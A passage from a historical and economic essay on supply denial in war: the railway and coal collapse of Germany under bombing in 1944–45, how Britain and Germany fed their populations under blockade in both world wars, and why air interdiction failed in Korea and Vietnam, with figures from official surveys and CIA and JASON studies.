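A few weeks before the surrender, Speer gave nitrogen back to the farmers. He had decided that the war was lost and that the next harvest mattered more than ammunition, so fertiliser had become the critical use of nitrogen.

### Railways and canals

A ministry can order a factory to give up its ball bearings, but something has to carry them to their new user, so a shortage of transport makes it harder to respond to every other shortage. Some wartime advisers saw this. Harrison and Voth contrast planners who looked for a key product, such as bearings or oil, with those who looked at how far goods had to travel. German industry relied on trains and barges to bring coal and ore to its furnaces and to take weapons to fronts that by 1942 were far from Germany's borders.

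The Survey found that the railways also had spare capacity, in both tracks and yards, and army traffic took priority over everything else. The bombers undermined this rationing by concentrating on marshalling yards, where crews sort wagons into new trains. A full load of coal can run straight from the mine to a power station, but smaller consignments have to pass through the yards. Parts and half-finished goods were therefore among the first things to stop moving, even those needed for tanks.

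Coal made up about 40 per cent of rail traffic, and the locomotives burned it too. In the Essen district, which shipped most of the Ruhr's coal, the railway supplied 21,400 coal wagons a day at the beginning of 1944. It supplied 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 in January 1945. The railways confiscated coal in transit to keep running, which left less for factories. Their own stocks still shrank from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. By March, locomotives in southern Germany stood idle for lack of coal.

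American analysts had estimated that Germany could spare 31 per cent of its railway capacity. Some observers had called the estimate defeatist, but it looks about right. Weekly freight loadings were about 900,000 wagons in mid-August 1944. They had fallen 22 per cent by the end of October and 39 per cent by 23 December, so they passed the 31 per cent mark between those dates. The Survey found that total output held up fairly well through November and fell sharply in nearly every industry from December. The match may be partly luck, because loadings are not the same as capacity and many industries had been slipping since late summer. The railway figures also understate the total loss of transport, since canals and rivers had carried more than a fifth of all freight and bombing had blocked the main water routes out of the Ruhr by mid-October.

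Steel stocks are further evidence that the problem was moving goods. Monthly steel production in Germany and the occupied countries fell from 2.57 million tons in July to 1 million in December, but at the end of the war investigators found that some industries had stocks that the Survey described as ranging "from comfortable to generous". In 1943 officials might have sent that steel to the firms that needed it most.

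Harrison and Voth also report a direct test by the British Bombing Survey Unit, which compared monthly shipments in 1944 across Germany's 31 railway districts, 23 of which the Allies had bombed heavily. Total shipments fell steeply from August, and the fall was entirely in the bombed districts. A general shortage of wagons or crews should have reduced shipments everywhere, so this is good evidence that bombing caused the fall. It isn't perfect, because the other eight districts included Oppeln in Upper Silesia, far from the western front, and nearness to the fighting may have disrupted traffic in other ways.

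The unit had to rely on timing to link the decline in railway traffic to the decline in weapons production. Over the last ten months of the war, German war production followed railway shipments down with a lag of one or two months, about what one would expect if factories were using up the coal and parts they had on hand. But two series that both fall for ten months will match fairly well at almost any lag, so the timing supports this explanation without proving it. Zuckerman had advocated railway bombing during the war, so he also had reason to welcome the result. The more independent American survey nevertheless called the attack on transport the "decisive blow".

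### Three phases

Harrison and Voth divide the air war into three phases, based on the unit's estimates of potential war production and the weight of bombing. Shortfalls are in index points (early 1942 = 100) and allow for lost territory.

| Period | Tons of bombs on economic targets, per quarter | Of which on transport | Shortfall in war production, per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1941 – March 1943 | 7,000 | 1,000 | none |
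| April 1943 – June 1944 | 81,000 | 27,000 | 16 points |
| July 1944 – March 1945 | 285,000 | 113,000 | 123 points |

On their reading, civilians absorbed all of the damage in the first phase, most of it in the second, and no more by the third. Between the second and third phases, the tonnage rose three and a half times and the shortfall nearly eight times. The shortfall per ton therefore more than doubled, as it would if there were a threshold beyond which civilians could not absorb further damage.

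Harrison and Voth call this account a conjecture. They dated the phases by production itself, starting the second when output fell below potential and the third when output began to decline, so the table can't independently show that Germany crossed a threshold at those dates. It also can't separate the effect of heavier bombing from that of better targets. Transport's share of the tonnage rose only from a third to two fifths, although much of the earlier transport bombing probably fell on France in preparation for the invasion.

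### What civilians had left

If civilians stopped absorbing the damage because they had little left to give up, their living conditions should have worsened sharply in 1944. Food rations did fall sharply, from an average of 2,435 calories a day for a member of a German worker's family in the first year of the war to 1,981 in 1943–44 and 1,671 in 1944–45. Workers in heavy jobs and children got more, and farmers, who fed themselves, ate better than anyone in the towns.

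National death statistics stop after 1943, but Bavaria's continue. In 1944 the death rate in the Bavarian countryside rose from 127 to 145 per 10,000 people, and in the towns from 122 to 191. Bombs may have caused many of the extra deaths in the towns, but they can't explain much of the rise in the countryside. Infant deaths also rose. Disease figures suggest that health declined more slowly. Recorded cases of tuberculosis of the lungs almost doubled between 1938 and 1943 and did not rise further in 1944.

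The Survey, by contrast, described the German diet as nutritionally adequate throughout the war, with about as many calories as the British diet. The ration figures don't quite refute that, since people also ate unrationed and black-market food. But the Bavarian deaths are hard to reconcile with an adequate diet, and the claim fits the Survey's generally rosy view of the German home front.

Hardship on this scale did not necessarily cause the collapse. The largest late cut in rations came in October 1944, after war production had begun to fall, and by then broken railways and lost farmland were themselves reducing the food supply. Civilian consumption in 1944 was still about 73 per cent of its 1939 level, and Nazi leaders remained afraid to demand more sacrifice. The evidence that railway failures caused the collapse is stronger than the evidence that exhaustion did, but the two explanations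 are compatible. With so little to spare at home, officials needed to move what remained quickly to the right place, and they could no longer do so.

### Lost territory, defeat and the weight of bombs

Some of Germany's economic losses in these months came from defeats on the ground. Soviet troops took the Romanian oilfields in August 1944, but by then bombing had cut synthetic aviation petrol output by more than 80 per cent. Lost territory accounted for 490,000 tons of the fall in monthly steel production between July and December, a little under a third. The British unit's estimate of potential arms output from plants still in German hands began to fall only in early 1945, months after actual output did. Because the estimate was based on plant capacity, it may miss the loss of French ore and other supplies from occupied countries, but the leftover stocks of steel suggest that a lack of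 ore did not stop the factories.

The effects of defeat at the front are harder to separate from those of the bombing, because each contributed to the other. The conquest of France let the Allies extend their railway attacks into Germany, and fuel shortages helped cause German defeats in battle. The economic collapse also came too late to explain the whole defeat. The Survey concluded that the full effects of the collapse had not reached the front lines when Allied armies overran them, though it thought Germany would have been unable to keep fighting effectively for more than a few months anyway.

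The Allies were also dropping far more bombs. In the second half of 1944 they dropped 481,400 tons on Germany, against 150,700 in all of 1943. Some targets that had survived light attacks failed under heavy ones. The 1943 raids on the Ruhr reduced its steel production by about 10 per cent, while the much heavier raids on its cities and railways in late 1944 reduced it by 80 per cent. Perhaps any basic industry would have failed under such heavy bombing. The Survey thought electricity might have, since the German grid was short of capacity throughout the war and the loss of 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of it. The Allies never made the grid a priority, so this was never tested.

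Bombers attacked German tank factories in August, September and October 1944, but the industry still reached its wartime peak of 1,854 tanks and other armoured vehicles in December. That month the army lacked the fuel to use the vehicles it had. Working out properly how much each cause contributed would require a model of the whole German war economy, and Harrison notes that no one has built one.

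Olson knew about the collapse and did not think it contradicted his argument, which he applied mainly to rich countries and partial cuts. According to the VoxEU commentary, his 1962 article rejected the idea that economic warfare was always pointless and gave German synthetic oil in 1944 and 1945 as a case his argument did not cover. The plants had lost about 95 per cent of their output, and few inessential uses of fuel remained to cut.

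The railways fit less well. They were still loading about three fifths of their normal freight when production broke down, so the cut was partial, and Germany was a rich country by the standards of the time. But reallocation also fails where regions are poorly connected. Germany had begun the war with one of the best railway systems in Europe, and by early 1945 bombing had left its regions poorly connected.

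## Food in Britain and Germany under blockade

Mancur Olson took his main evidence from Britain, which kept its ports and railways working through both world wars. In his 1963 book, he asked how the country most dependent on foreign trade had survived the wars with Napoleon and both world wars without a famine. The wars with France are the weakest test, because the French mainly attacked Britain's exports, and food still ran very short in 1795–96 and 1801. In the world wars, Germany used submarines to try to cut off Britain's food imports, and the statistics are good enough to show what people gave up.

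### Britain in the Second World War

Before the war, Britain imported nearly two thirds of its calories and more than three quarters of its wheat, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. Harrison and Voth report that by 1942 food was arriving at half the rate of the war's first nine months. Officials rationed shipping space among foods. *Food* (Hammond, 1951), the official history of British wartime food policy, gives the tonnages.

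| Imports, million tons a year | 1934–38 | 1944 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal feed | 5.1 | 0.2 | −96% |
| Fruit and vegetables | 2.6 | 0.6 | −75% |
| Sugar | 2.2 | 1.2 | −47% |
| Wheat and flour | 5.5 | 3.6 | −34% |
| Dairy products and eggs | 0.9 | 0.7 | −27% |
| Oilseeds, oils and fats | 1.9 | 2.0 | +3% |
| Meat | 1.5 | 1.8 | +16% |
| All food and feed | 22.5 | 11.2 | −50% |

Imports of feed almost disappeared, while imports of everything else together fell by 37 per cent, an uneven pattern that points to reallocation.

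Feed was the obvious import to cut because animals use most of what they eat to stay alive. The feed Britain imported each year before the war contained about 18 trillion calories, at roughly 3,400 calories per kilogram. Weir, in *German Submarine Blockade, Overseas Imports, and British Military Production*, estimates that the farm output that depended on imported feed and seed contained about 4 trillion, so people got back less than a quarter of the calories. A ton of imported wheat provided nearly four times as much food as a ton of imported feed, even if the miller removed 15 per cent of it as bran.

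By 1943–44 the output that depended on imported feed and seed had fallen to about 1 trillion calories. The fall was equivalent to about 170 calories a day for each of some 48 million people, or 6 per cent of the pre-war diet. It saved Britain 4.9 million tons of imports a year, more than two fifths of the total reduction in imports. Some of the ships could carry meat instead, which takes far less space than the feed needed to produce it.

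Britain could also feed more people from the same land by ploughing up pasture for crops. In 1939 the government offered farmers £2 for each acre of pasture they ploughed, which according to History Today was twice what the ploughing cost. By 1944 the area under crops had grown from 8.3 to 13.7 million acres. The magazine Countryfile cites wartime calculations that an acre of permanent grass fed one or two people, an acre of wheat 20 and an acre of potatoes 40. These numbers are far too high for a complete diet, since a fair yield at the time was a ton of wheat per acre, which has enough calories for about three people for a year. But it is believable that an acre of wheat fed at least ten times as many people as an acre of grass.

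British farmers roughly doubled their harvests of wheat and potatoes between 1939 and 1943. The number of pigs fell from 4.4 million to 1.8 million and the number of poultry fell by a third, because both eat grain that people could eat. The number of cattle rose slightly, because cows can live largely on grass and a dairy herd gives more calories and protein for its feed than animals raised for meat. Millers also kept more of each grain in the flour. By Weir's figures, they made 15 per cent more flour in 1943 than in 1939, although the supply of wheat fell 3 per cent. British farms produced 29 trillion calories in 1943–44, up from 19 trillion before the war.

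The resulting diet was duller. By 1944, according to Hammond's figures, each person's yearly supply of potatoes had risen from 176 to 275 pounds and of grain products from 210 to 253. Sugar had fallen from 110 pounds to 76, and meat from 110 to 96.

Calories per person probably fell slightly early in the war, although Harrison and Voth describe them as essentially constant throughout. Hammond gives estimates of 2,984 a day before the war, 2,772 in 1940 and 2,864 in 1942. Hammond warned that a different choice of conversion factors for certain foods could move the total by more than 100 calories, and so treated the diet from 1940 onwards as constant. But the initial drop of 212 calories, or 7 per cent, is about twice that margin, so it was probably real.

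Other evidence suggests that Britain was not close to starving. The government never rationed bread or potatoes during the war, so people who wanted more calories could buy more of either. It kept food prices down with subsidies that grew from £13 million in the first year to £162 million in the last. The Ministry of Food also increased its stocks from 3.9 million tons at the end of 1940 to 6.7 million at the end of 1943, which it would hardly have done if people urgently needed the food. Civilian death rates rose in 1940 but were below their pre-war level by 1942. Clothing, fuel and household goods were much scarcer than food because the government chose to protect the food supply at their expense.

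### The First World War

In 1914 Germany seemed less vulnerable to blockade than Britain. It produced about 80 per cent of its food, while Britain produced about 35 per cent, according to *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (Broadberry and Vonyó, 2025). German grain tariffs had reached around 40 per cent, and German farmers grew 60 per cent more wheat in 1913 than in 1885. Britain let foreign grain in freely, and its wheat output fell by more than a quarter over the same period.

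At the end of 1916 the German navy calculated that it could starve Britain out of the war within six months by sinking up to 600,000 tons of shipping a month. In April 1917 total sinkings reached 881,000 tons. Yet average food consumption, measured for a man doing ordinary physical work, fell only from 3,442 calories a day before the war to 3,320 in 1917. Such a man was thought to need 3,300.

For the first two years of the war, Britain adapted mainly through prices. Shipping became more expensive, which raised the price of imports, so people bought less. From early 1917 the government restricted non-essential imports directly, and it eventually bought and sold 85 per cent of the country's food. It also shifted its purchases to North America, because a ship can make more voyages a year on a shorter route. North America's share of British imports rose from 25 per cent in 1914 to 49 per cent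 in 1918. Firms and builders put off new construction, which freed the shipping space that timber and steel would have taken. In 1918 farmers harvested nearly 50 per cent more wheat than in 1917, while beef output fell by a third and pork output by half.

In Germany the official ration dropped to 1,344 calories a day in autumn 1916 and to 1,100 the following summer, and people turned to the black market to survive. In 1917, before the influenza pandemic, the death rate among German women was 23 per cent higher than in 1913, while in England and Wales the rate among women was 7 per cent lower.

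Broadberry and Vonyó conclude that the blockade caused between 17.5 and 27.6 per cent of the fall in Germany's food consumption, though many Germans and many historians have blamed it for the hunger. They reach the higher figure by multiplying each source's share of the pre-war food supply by how far supply from that source had fallen by 1918.

| Source of food | Share of supply in 1913 | Fall by 1918 | Loss as share of 1913 consumption | Share of total loss |
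|---|---|---|---|---|
| German farms | 80% | 40% | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| Imports | 20% | 61% | 12.2% | 27.6% |

The 61 per cent fall is for German imports of every kind, and food imports may have fallen further. But even a complete halt in food imports would account for only 38 per cent of the loss.

The claim that the blockade played no part in the decline of German farming is more doubtful. Germany had imported nitrates for fertiliser, and when these imports stopped, munitions factories took much of the nitrogen that German chemists could make as a replacement. If the blockade caused even a quarter of the fall in farm output, its share of the total food loss rises to 46 per cent. But the blockade did not cause all the lost imports, since the German currency was losing value and Germany could no longer attract supplies from neutral countries by paying high prices. "At most a quarter" therefore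 seems too precise, but the main finding, that most of the missing food was food Germany had previously grown itself, is fairly secure. Between 1916 and 1917, monthly imports of rye and wheat fell by about 17,000 tons, while German production of them fell by 282,000.

Broadberry and Vonyó blame the demands of the war economy. The army took men and horses from farms, and factories turned to weapons and made little for farmers to buy. When the government capped the prices of certain foods, farmers produced others instead, ate more of what they grew, or sold it illegally.

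German officials also tried to save grain by reducing livestock, as Britain did 25 years later. On the advice of an expert commission, they had 9 million pigs killed by mid-April 1915. But pigs produced manure, which Germany needed because artificial fertiliser was scarce, and the slaughter reduced the food supply.

Germany reallocated resources on a large scale, though much of this was from farming to munitions. This kept guns supplied at the expense of civilians, which is consistent with the displacement effect. But munitions workers also had to eat, so food was a critical use of resources, and the government had treated much of it as a low priority.

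### Wealth, markets and self-sufficiency

VoxEU attributes hunger in nearly self-sufficient countries to poverty and badly connected markets. Poverty matters partly because few animals eat grain where people already live on bread and potatoes, so there is little grain to divert to people. The British diet of the 1930s included more than two pounds of meat and more than two pounds of sugar a week, which left plenty of room for cuts.

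Wealth can't explain much of the difference between Britain and Germany in 1914–18, however, because Germany was also a rich industrial country. The state of their markets explains more, although Britain did not have free trade in food, since the government handled 85 per cent of the nation's supply. British farmers still had good reasons to grow more and sell it. In 1917 Parliament guaranteed minimum grain prices for several years, although market prices stayed so high that the guarantee cost nothing during the war. German price controls gave farmers reasons to hold food back.

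Imported food was also easier for a government to control. Hammond points out that it came through ships and ports, where officials could take charge of it, whereas home-grown livestock and potatoes were much harder to manage. Germany's food was spread over a great many farms, and each farmer could hide some of it.

Years of cheap foreign grain had also left Britain with much grassland. The soil there had stored up fertility, so it gave high yields when farmers ploughed it in 1917 and 1918. Germany had been encouraging its farmers to grow grain since 1879, so it had less to gain from ploughing more land.

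The two governments drew opposite lessons. Britain repealed its price guarantees in 1921, a decision farmers called the "Great Betrayal", and entered the next war about as dependent on foreign food as before. Germany tried to become self-sufficient, and in the 1930s it paid 20 to 40 per cent above world prices for essential materials from south-eastern Europe.

A comparison of two countries can't show how much each of these factors mattered. Ships could also still reach Britain, a decisive advantage that had nothing to do with farms or markets.

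### Convoys, American shipyards and Allied aid

William Beveridge, who wrote the standard account of British food control in the First World War, thought that feeding the country had depended on holding off the submarines. If that failed, in a phrase Hammond quotes, "then nothing availed". From May 1917 the navy gathered merchant ships into escorted convoys. Submarines sank 102 ships in 16,693 convoy sailings before the end of the war. American shipyards helped replace the ships already lost, and from May 1918 the Allied and neutral fleets were growing again. British imports of all kinds fell by only 16 per cent between 1916 and 1917, partly because the government had deliberately cut them. Because so much of the supply kept arriving, the First World War is a weaker test of reallocation than the Second.

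The main Allied and neutral fleets began the Second World War with a little over 30 million tons of shipping and lost 21.5 million tons to enemy action. From 1943 American yards built ships faster than the enemy could sink them. Even in the worst full year, only about 5 per cent of the food bound for Britain was lost at sea. Imports still fell by half, because sunken ships could make no more voyages and the surviving ships had to wait for convoys and then for space in crowded western ports.

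Under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid, Britain also received food it did not have to pay for at the time. Lend-Lease food from the United States made up 7 per cent of the tonnage arriving in 1941 and 15 per cent in 1943, or nearly a quarter in 1943 if Lend-Lease sugar from the Caribbean is included. A country that had run out of dollars and had no rich ally would have found it much harder to replace feed with imported meat and cheese.

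Weir argues that keeping people fed still reduced Britain's weapons production, because the country had mobilised so fully that it had no surplus civilian output left to absorb the loss of imports. But the estimated effect is small, at most a few percentage points of military production. Dry-cargo imports, which exclude oil, fell by 37 per cent between 1940 and 1943, yet industry got more steel and far more aluminium than in peacetime, largely because Britain imported finished metal instead of ore. In 1939 Britain imported more than four tons of bauxite and aluminium for every ton of aluminium it obtained, and in 1942 only one.

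Weir estimates that replacing imports with home production took about 1 per cent of the civilian workforce. The "few percentage points" are a judgement, not a calculation, and exclude the warships that guarded convoys and the merchant ships built to replace losses. The full military burden of the submarine campaign was therefore larger, although the United States and Canada carried much of it.

A rough calorie count shows how much of Britain's survival remains to be explained by reallocation. Weir's totals imply that British farms supplied about 1,100 calories per person a day before the war and 1,650 in 1943–44. Subtracting these from Hammond's consumption figures leaves about 1,900 from imports before the war and 1,200 in 1943. Britain therefore lost about 700 imported calories per person a day, replaced about 550 with home production, and ate about 150 fewer.

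Reallocation could not have saved Britain by itself. If the submarines had stopped imports completely, the enlarged farm output would have given people 1,650 calories a day, about the ration of a German worker's family in the last year of the war. But if imports had fallen as they did and farm output had stayed at its peacetime level, people would have had about 2,300 calories a day, nearly a quarter less than before the war.

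Some of the 550 calories came from extra farm workers and many more tractors rather than from reallocation. The account also leaves out what Britain gained by importing wheat and meat instead of feed. Olson estimated that growing more food at home and eating more bread and potatoes saved 50 million tons of shipping over the war, nearly two years' worth of peacetime imports other than oil.

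## Korea and Vietnam: armies that needed very little

Britain got through the submarine campaigns by giving up prewar luxuries such as sugar and grain-fed pork. The armies that American aircraft tried to cut off in Korea and Vietnam had few luxuries to give up, but they needed very little. In both wars the aircraft mainly attacked the roads and railways leading to the front, a strategy air forces call interdiction. In the formula for the denial threshold, the supply S is what those routes could carry, and the critical requirement R is what the army at the front had to receive.

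### Korea, 1951–52

By July 1951, a year into the Korean War, the front had settled near the 38th parallel and truce talks were starting. The US Eighth Army calculated that the Chinese and North Koreans were using the lull to stockpile 800 tons of supplies a day. In August the US Air Force began Operation Strangle, a campaign against North Korea's railways. It expected the campaign to leave the enemy unable to oppose the Eighth Army effectively. According to *The Korean Air War*, a CIA study written during the Vietnam War to draw lessons from Korea, the Air Force flew nearly 82,000 sorties against supply lines over the next eleven months.

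The Chinese and North Koreans had about 60 divisions near the front. In *Some Historical Notes on Air Interdiction in Korea*, a RAND Corporation paper, Carter (1966) puts the needs of one of these divisions, with 10,000 men, at 48 tons a day. An American division of 16,000 men needed 500 tons. That is about 10 pounds a day for each Chinese or North Korean soldier, compared with more than 60 for each American. The Chinese and North Koreans needed less partly because they lived off the land. Units that received no rations got food from farmers in exchange for "rice notes", which the farmers could cash or use to pay taxes, and the troops used captured food and weapons whenever they could.

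The table compares these needs with what the two main railway lines could carry. The last row applies the American rate to the 600,000 men at the front.

| | Tons a day |
|---|---|
| Peacetime capacity of the two lines | 11,000–14,000 |
| Deliveries by rail under attack | 500–2,000 |
| Needs of 60 Chinese and North Korean divisions | 2,700–3,000 |
| Needs of the same number of men at the American rate | about 19,000 |

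At a requirement of 3,000 tons, the bombers had to cut rail deliveries by between 73 and 79 per cent to reach the denial threshold. Measured against peacetime capacity, they cut them by more than 80 per cent, yet the front did not go short, because lorries, ox-carts and porters made up the difference. An Air Force staff study of April 1952 concluded that the enemy was receiving more than the minimum and had stockpiled about 100,000 tons in seven months, enough for 37 days. That is a little under 500 tons a day, so the bombing may have slowed the stockpiling. But the same study also quotes an estimate of 1,000 tons a day, which would mean the stockpiling had speeded up.

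Substituting lorries for trains was feasible only because the tonnage was small. A lorry covered about 60 miles a night and took ten nights to travel from the Manchurian border to the front and back. At two and a half tons a load, delivering 1,500 tons a night would have taken about 6,000 lorries. Delivering half of what the same number of Americans used would have taken more than 37,000. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed 33,210 vehicles in eleven months, equivalent to half of the 6,000-lorry fleet every month, but its own historians think pilots greatly exaggerated. North Korean drivers carried oily rags to burn during attacks so that their lorries would look destroyed.

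Fast repairs also kept some trains running. The Chinese and North Koreans stationed 50 men at every major station and ten men every four miles along the track, and these crews could draft local civilians. They mended an ordinary cut in two to six hours and a key bridge in about two days, while similar bridges in Europe had taken several weeks during the Second World War. In March 1952 the Air Force used nearly all its fighter-bombers to drop about 450 tons of bombs on one stretch of line in 48 hours. The attack closed that line for about a week, but other lines stayed open. At Wa-dong, where a railway crossed a main road in a narrow valley, bombers dropped almost 4,000 bombs in 44 days and closed the railway for seven days at most.

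The small requirement seems to have mattered more than the fast repairs. If repairs had been slow, lorries would have had to carry all 3,000 tons. That would have meant doubling the fleet to about 12,000, which would have been hard but perhaps possible. If the troops had consumed supplies at the American rate, they would have needed 19,000 tons, more than even undamaged lines could carry.

The requirement was also small because the front was quiet. Carter argues that interdiction works only against an enemy who is using up supplies quickly, and the Chinese could usually choose when to fight. An earlier operation, also called Strangle, attacked the roads behind the front in May 1951, while the Eighth Army was advancing. It seemed to work until mid-June, when the advance slackened and the operation's effect faded. But the Chinese were also learning to repair the roads quickly, so the timing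 is only weak evidence for Carter's argument. According to the CIA paper, the later campaign may still have kept China from launching more large offensives. If so, 3,000 tons a day was enough to hold the line but too little for a breakthrough.

### How much the southern forces needed from outside

From March 1965 until 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. One aim was to stop the North from supplying the Communist forces in South Vietnam, which consisted of Viet Cong guerrillas and a growing number of North Vietnamese regulars. Most of the supplies travelled by lorry through Laos, on the network of roads and tracks known as the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

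The communist forces in South Vietnam needed few supplies from outside. *Possible Effects of a Proposed US Course of Action on DRV Capability*, a US intelligence estimate of February 1966, put the supplies that reached the South from North Vietnam in all of 1965 at well under 10,000 tons, or less than 27 tons a day. By April 1967, after more regulars had arrived, CIA (1967) estimated that the communist forces in the South needed 165 to 185 tons a day, of which 50 to 70 had to come from outside the country. The whole force therefore needed at most about a seventh as much from outside as one American division had used in Korea.

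About two thirds of the total was food, and the troops found most of it in South Vietnam. They increasingly needed outside supplies because the regulars carried Chinese and Soviet weapons, which could not fire captured American ammunition, and because rice from the Mekong Delta in the far south had become harder to move north. Rice from Cambodia largely solved the food problem and left the trail free for ammunition. Cambodia may have supplied 20,000 tons in 1966, or 55 tons a day, when the southern forces needed only about 29 tons of food a day from abroad.

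The roads could carry far more than the army needed. The CIA's *Evaluation of Alternative Programs for Bombing North Vietnam* (1967) estimated that after two years of bombing, North Vietnam could still move at least 400 tons a day to the South Vietnamese border. The army needed 50 to 70 tons a day, so the denial threshold was between 82 and 88 per cent. Even at 180 tons a day, which American scientists designing a barrier across the trail used as a likely upper limit, the threshold would have been 55 per cent.

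A case study found that bombing had reduced the capacity of roads in North Vietnam by 25 per cent at most. The rainy season had a larger effect on the main road to the Mu Gia Pass, on the Laotian border, cutting its capacity from 740 tons a day to 250. In the dry season of 1966–67 an average of 23 lorries a day used that road, less than a tenth of what it could take. The analysts called this spare capacity a "deep cushion". Unlike the cushion that protected British diets, it did not have to be taken from anyone else.

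By early 1969, American agencies agreed that bombing was also destroying between 20 and 35 per cent of the supplies passing through Laos. The military command in Saigon thought the enemy could not replace these losses. But to deliver 70 tons after losing 35 per cent, North Vietnam had to send only 108 tons, which the roads could easily carry. Its allies supplied the goods, so it had plenty to send.

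These estimates are rough, and the true requirement could easily have been 50 percent higher. They are not circular, however, because the analysts of April 1967 calculated the total from captured documents and interrogations about rations, weapons and ammunition. The analysts' weakest assumption was how often each unit fought, which they varied from one day in 15 to one day in 45.

The staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected that the usual statistics did not capture the gradual erosion of the enemy's stockpiles, and that the effects might not appear for months or even years. This was reasonable, but the flow of men and supplies to the South grew substantially over the following years, which would have been very unlikely if North Vietnam had been running down its reserves.

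### Repair, foreign suppliers and limits on targets

In the summer of 1966, a group of leading scientists studied the bombing for Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, through JASON, a body that advised the government on military technology. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, quotes their report at length. The scientists found that by July 1966 the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. They gave several reasons besides the small volume of supplies.

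Repair kept the roads' capacity up. North Vietnam put about 300,000 people to work on its transport routes, built bypasses around vulnerable points and replaced bridges with fords and ferries. In 1966 it built more than 400 miles of new road in Laos. Without any repairs the roads would eventually have closed, but the repairs didn't have to be especially good. The CIA calculated that even if bombing became twice as effective, the two main routes into Laos could still carry at least five times as much as they were carrying.

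Bombing factories made little difference because the weapons came from abroad. In Korea, American bombers had destroyed or badly damaged 18 of 20 chosen industrial targets by September 1950, and in June 1952 they knocked out about 90 per cent of North Korea's electricity. Neither attack had much effect at the front, because China and the Soviet Union supplied the weapons and American aircraft could not bomb the factories there. North Vietnam also made few weapons. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, which quotes a second JASON study from December 1967, North Vietnam's allies had sent about $1.6 billion in aid since the bombing began, more than four times the value of the damage it had caused.

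The attack on North Vietnam's petrol in the summer of 1966 also failed because fuel kept arriving from abroad. The country had no oil wells or refineries and kept 97 per cent of its storage capacity at 13 sites, so the Joint Chiefs expected it to recover poorly. Within a month, bombers had reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of the bulk storage. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study based on the Pentagon Papers, found no evidence of shortages that were more than local and temporary. Tankers unloaded onto barges, more fuel arrived in drums, and the North Vietnamese scattered the drums around the country. The bombing destroyed only storage tanks, whereas the Allies in 1944 had destroyed the plants that made Germany's fuel.

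Many officers blamed the poor results on political limits. President Lyndon Johnson's administration expanded the target list slowly, which gave the North time to adapt, and kept bombers away from the ports and much of the industry because it feared Chinese intervention. A Senate subcommittee under John Stennis made this case in an August 1967 report, reprinted in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Stennis Slams McNamara* (2012). The JASON scientists agreed that the limits had weakened the campaign but thought they could not alone explain its failure. By October 1967 aircraft had struck nearly every significant target outside Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, and supplies were still flowing. The second JASON study compared nine bombing strategies, including mining the ports, and found none that would reduce the flow to near the minimum that communist forces in the South needed.

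The CIA's import figures suggest how much difference the ports might have made. In 1967 North Vietnam could import about 14,000 tons a day and needed about 3,000 for essential military and economic purposes, so the threshold for cutting into essential supplies was a 79 per cent loss of capacity. The best possible campaign against every land and sea route would have cut capacity by 72 per cent, to 3,900 tons a day. Essential goods would still have got through, with only 900 tons a day to spare, but North Vietnam would have had to let its modern industry stop, a reallocation in Olson's sense. In 1965, for instance, about half of its rail imports were coal for the blast furnaces at a single site.

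### The offensive of 1972

At the end of March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with more than a dozen divisions, hundreds of tanks and heavy artillery. The United States resumed large-scale bombing of the North and mined its ports in May.

The intelligence estimate of February 1966 predicted that if the Communists brought in heavier weapons, their supply needs would rise much faster than their numbers. It also predicted that heavy bombing could not reduce their current effort but would probably limit its growth. The CIA's figures of April 1967 suggest how quickly rising needs could use up the spare road capacity. The southern forces needed about 41 tons a day from outside, apart from ammunition. Their ammunition needs rose in proportion to the fighting, from 10 tons a day if each unit fought one day in 45 to 31 tons if it fought one day in 15. The last three rows of the table apply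 the same arithmetic to heavier fighting and keep the 1967 road capacity of 400 tons.

| How often each unit fights | Tons needed from outside per day | Denial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 45 | 51 | 87% |
| One day in 15 | 72 | 82% |
| One day in 5 | 134 | 67% |
| Every second day | 273 | 32% |
| Every day | 506 | none: needs exceed capacity |

The table describes the lightly armed army of 1967. The CIA treated that army's fuel needs as negligible, but an army with tanks needs a significant amount of fuel. Heavy guns also add to the weight of supplies. A shell for the 130-millimetre gun that North Vietnam used in 1972 weighs over 70 pounds, about as much as seven of the mortar shells the Chinese fired in Korea. On the other hand, the roads had improved since 1967, and some of the invading divisions crossed directly from North to South Vietnam instead of going through Laos. The table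 therefore shows how strongly the threshold depended on the fighting, but it doesn't give the threshold for 1972.

Robert Pape, the political scientist who doubted the record of sanctions, made this contrast a central case in the 1996 book *Bombing to Win*. Pape argues that bombing changes a government's policy by making its military strategy unworkable, and hardly ever by hurting civilians. Guerrillas need few supplies and get many of them from the population, so the bombing of 1965 to 1968 could not make their strategy unworkable. A mechanised offensive depends on a steady flow of fuel and ammunition, which bombing can interrupt. In October 1972 North Vietnam dropped its demand that the South's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, leave office before a ceasefire. Pape credits much of this concession to air power, which had helped defeat the offensive.

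The bombing had changed as well as the army, which complicates Pape's argument. The United States had finally mined the ports and lifted many of the limits on targets. Its laser-guided bombs also brought down bridges that had survived years of attacks. By the CIA's figures for 1967, attacks on the ports and railways would have left North Vietnam only a thin margin even without a new offensive. In the model, S fell just as R rose, so we can't tell from this case how much the army's larger needs mattered on their own.

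North Vietnam had also built up stocks before it attacked, and the mining began nearly six weeks later, when the offensive was already meeting strong resistance. Aircraft were bombing North Vietnamese tanks and massed troops directly, and South Vietnamese garrisons were holding out in besieged An Loc. Attacks on supply lines probably did more to prevent North Vietnam from renewing the offensive than to stop it. Even so, its losses of tanks and guns would have increased its need for supplies.

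The peace agreement is weak evidence about the effect of cutting supplies, because North Vietnam had other reasons to sign. The terms removed the remaining American troops and let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, and both of North Vietnam's main suppliers were seeking better relations with Washington. The rate at which an army uses ammunition and fuel also predicts its vulnerability better than whether it is fighting a guerrilla or conventional war. The CIA was already describing coordinated attacks by large regular units in April 1967, when the communist forces in the South needed no more than 70 tons of supplies a day from outside.

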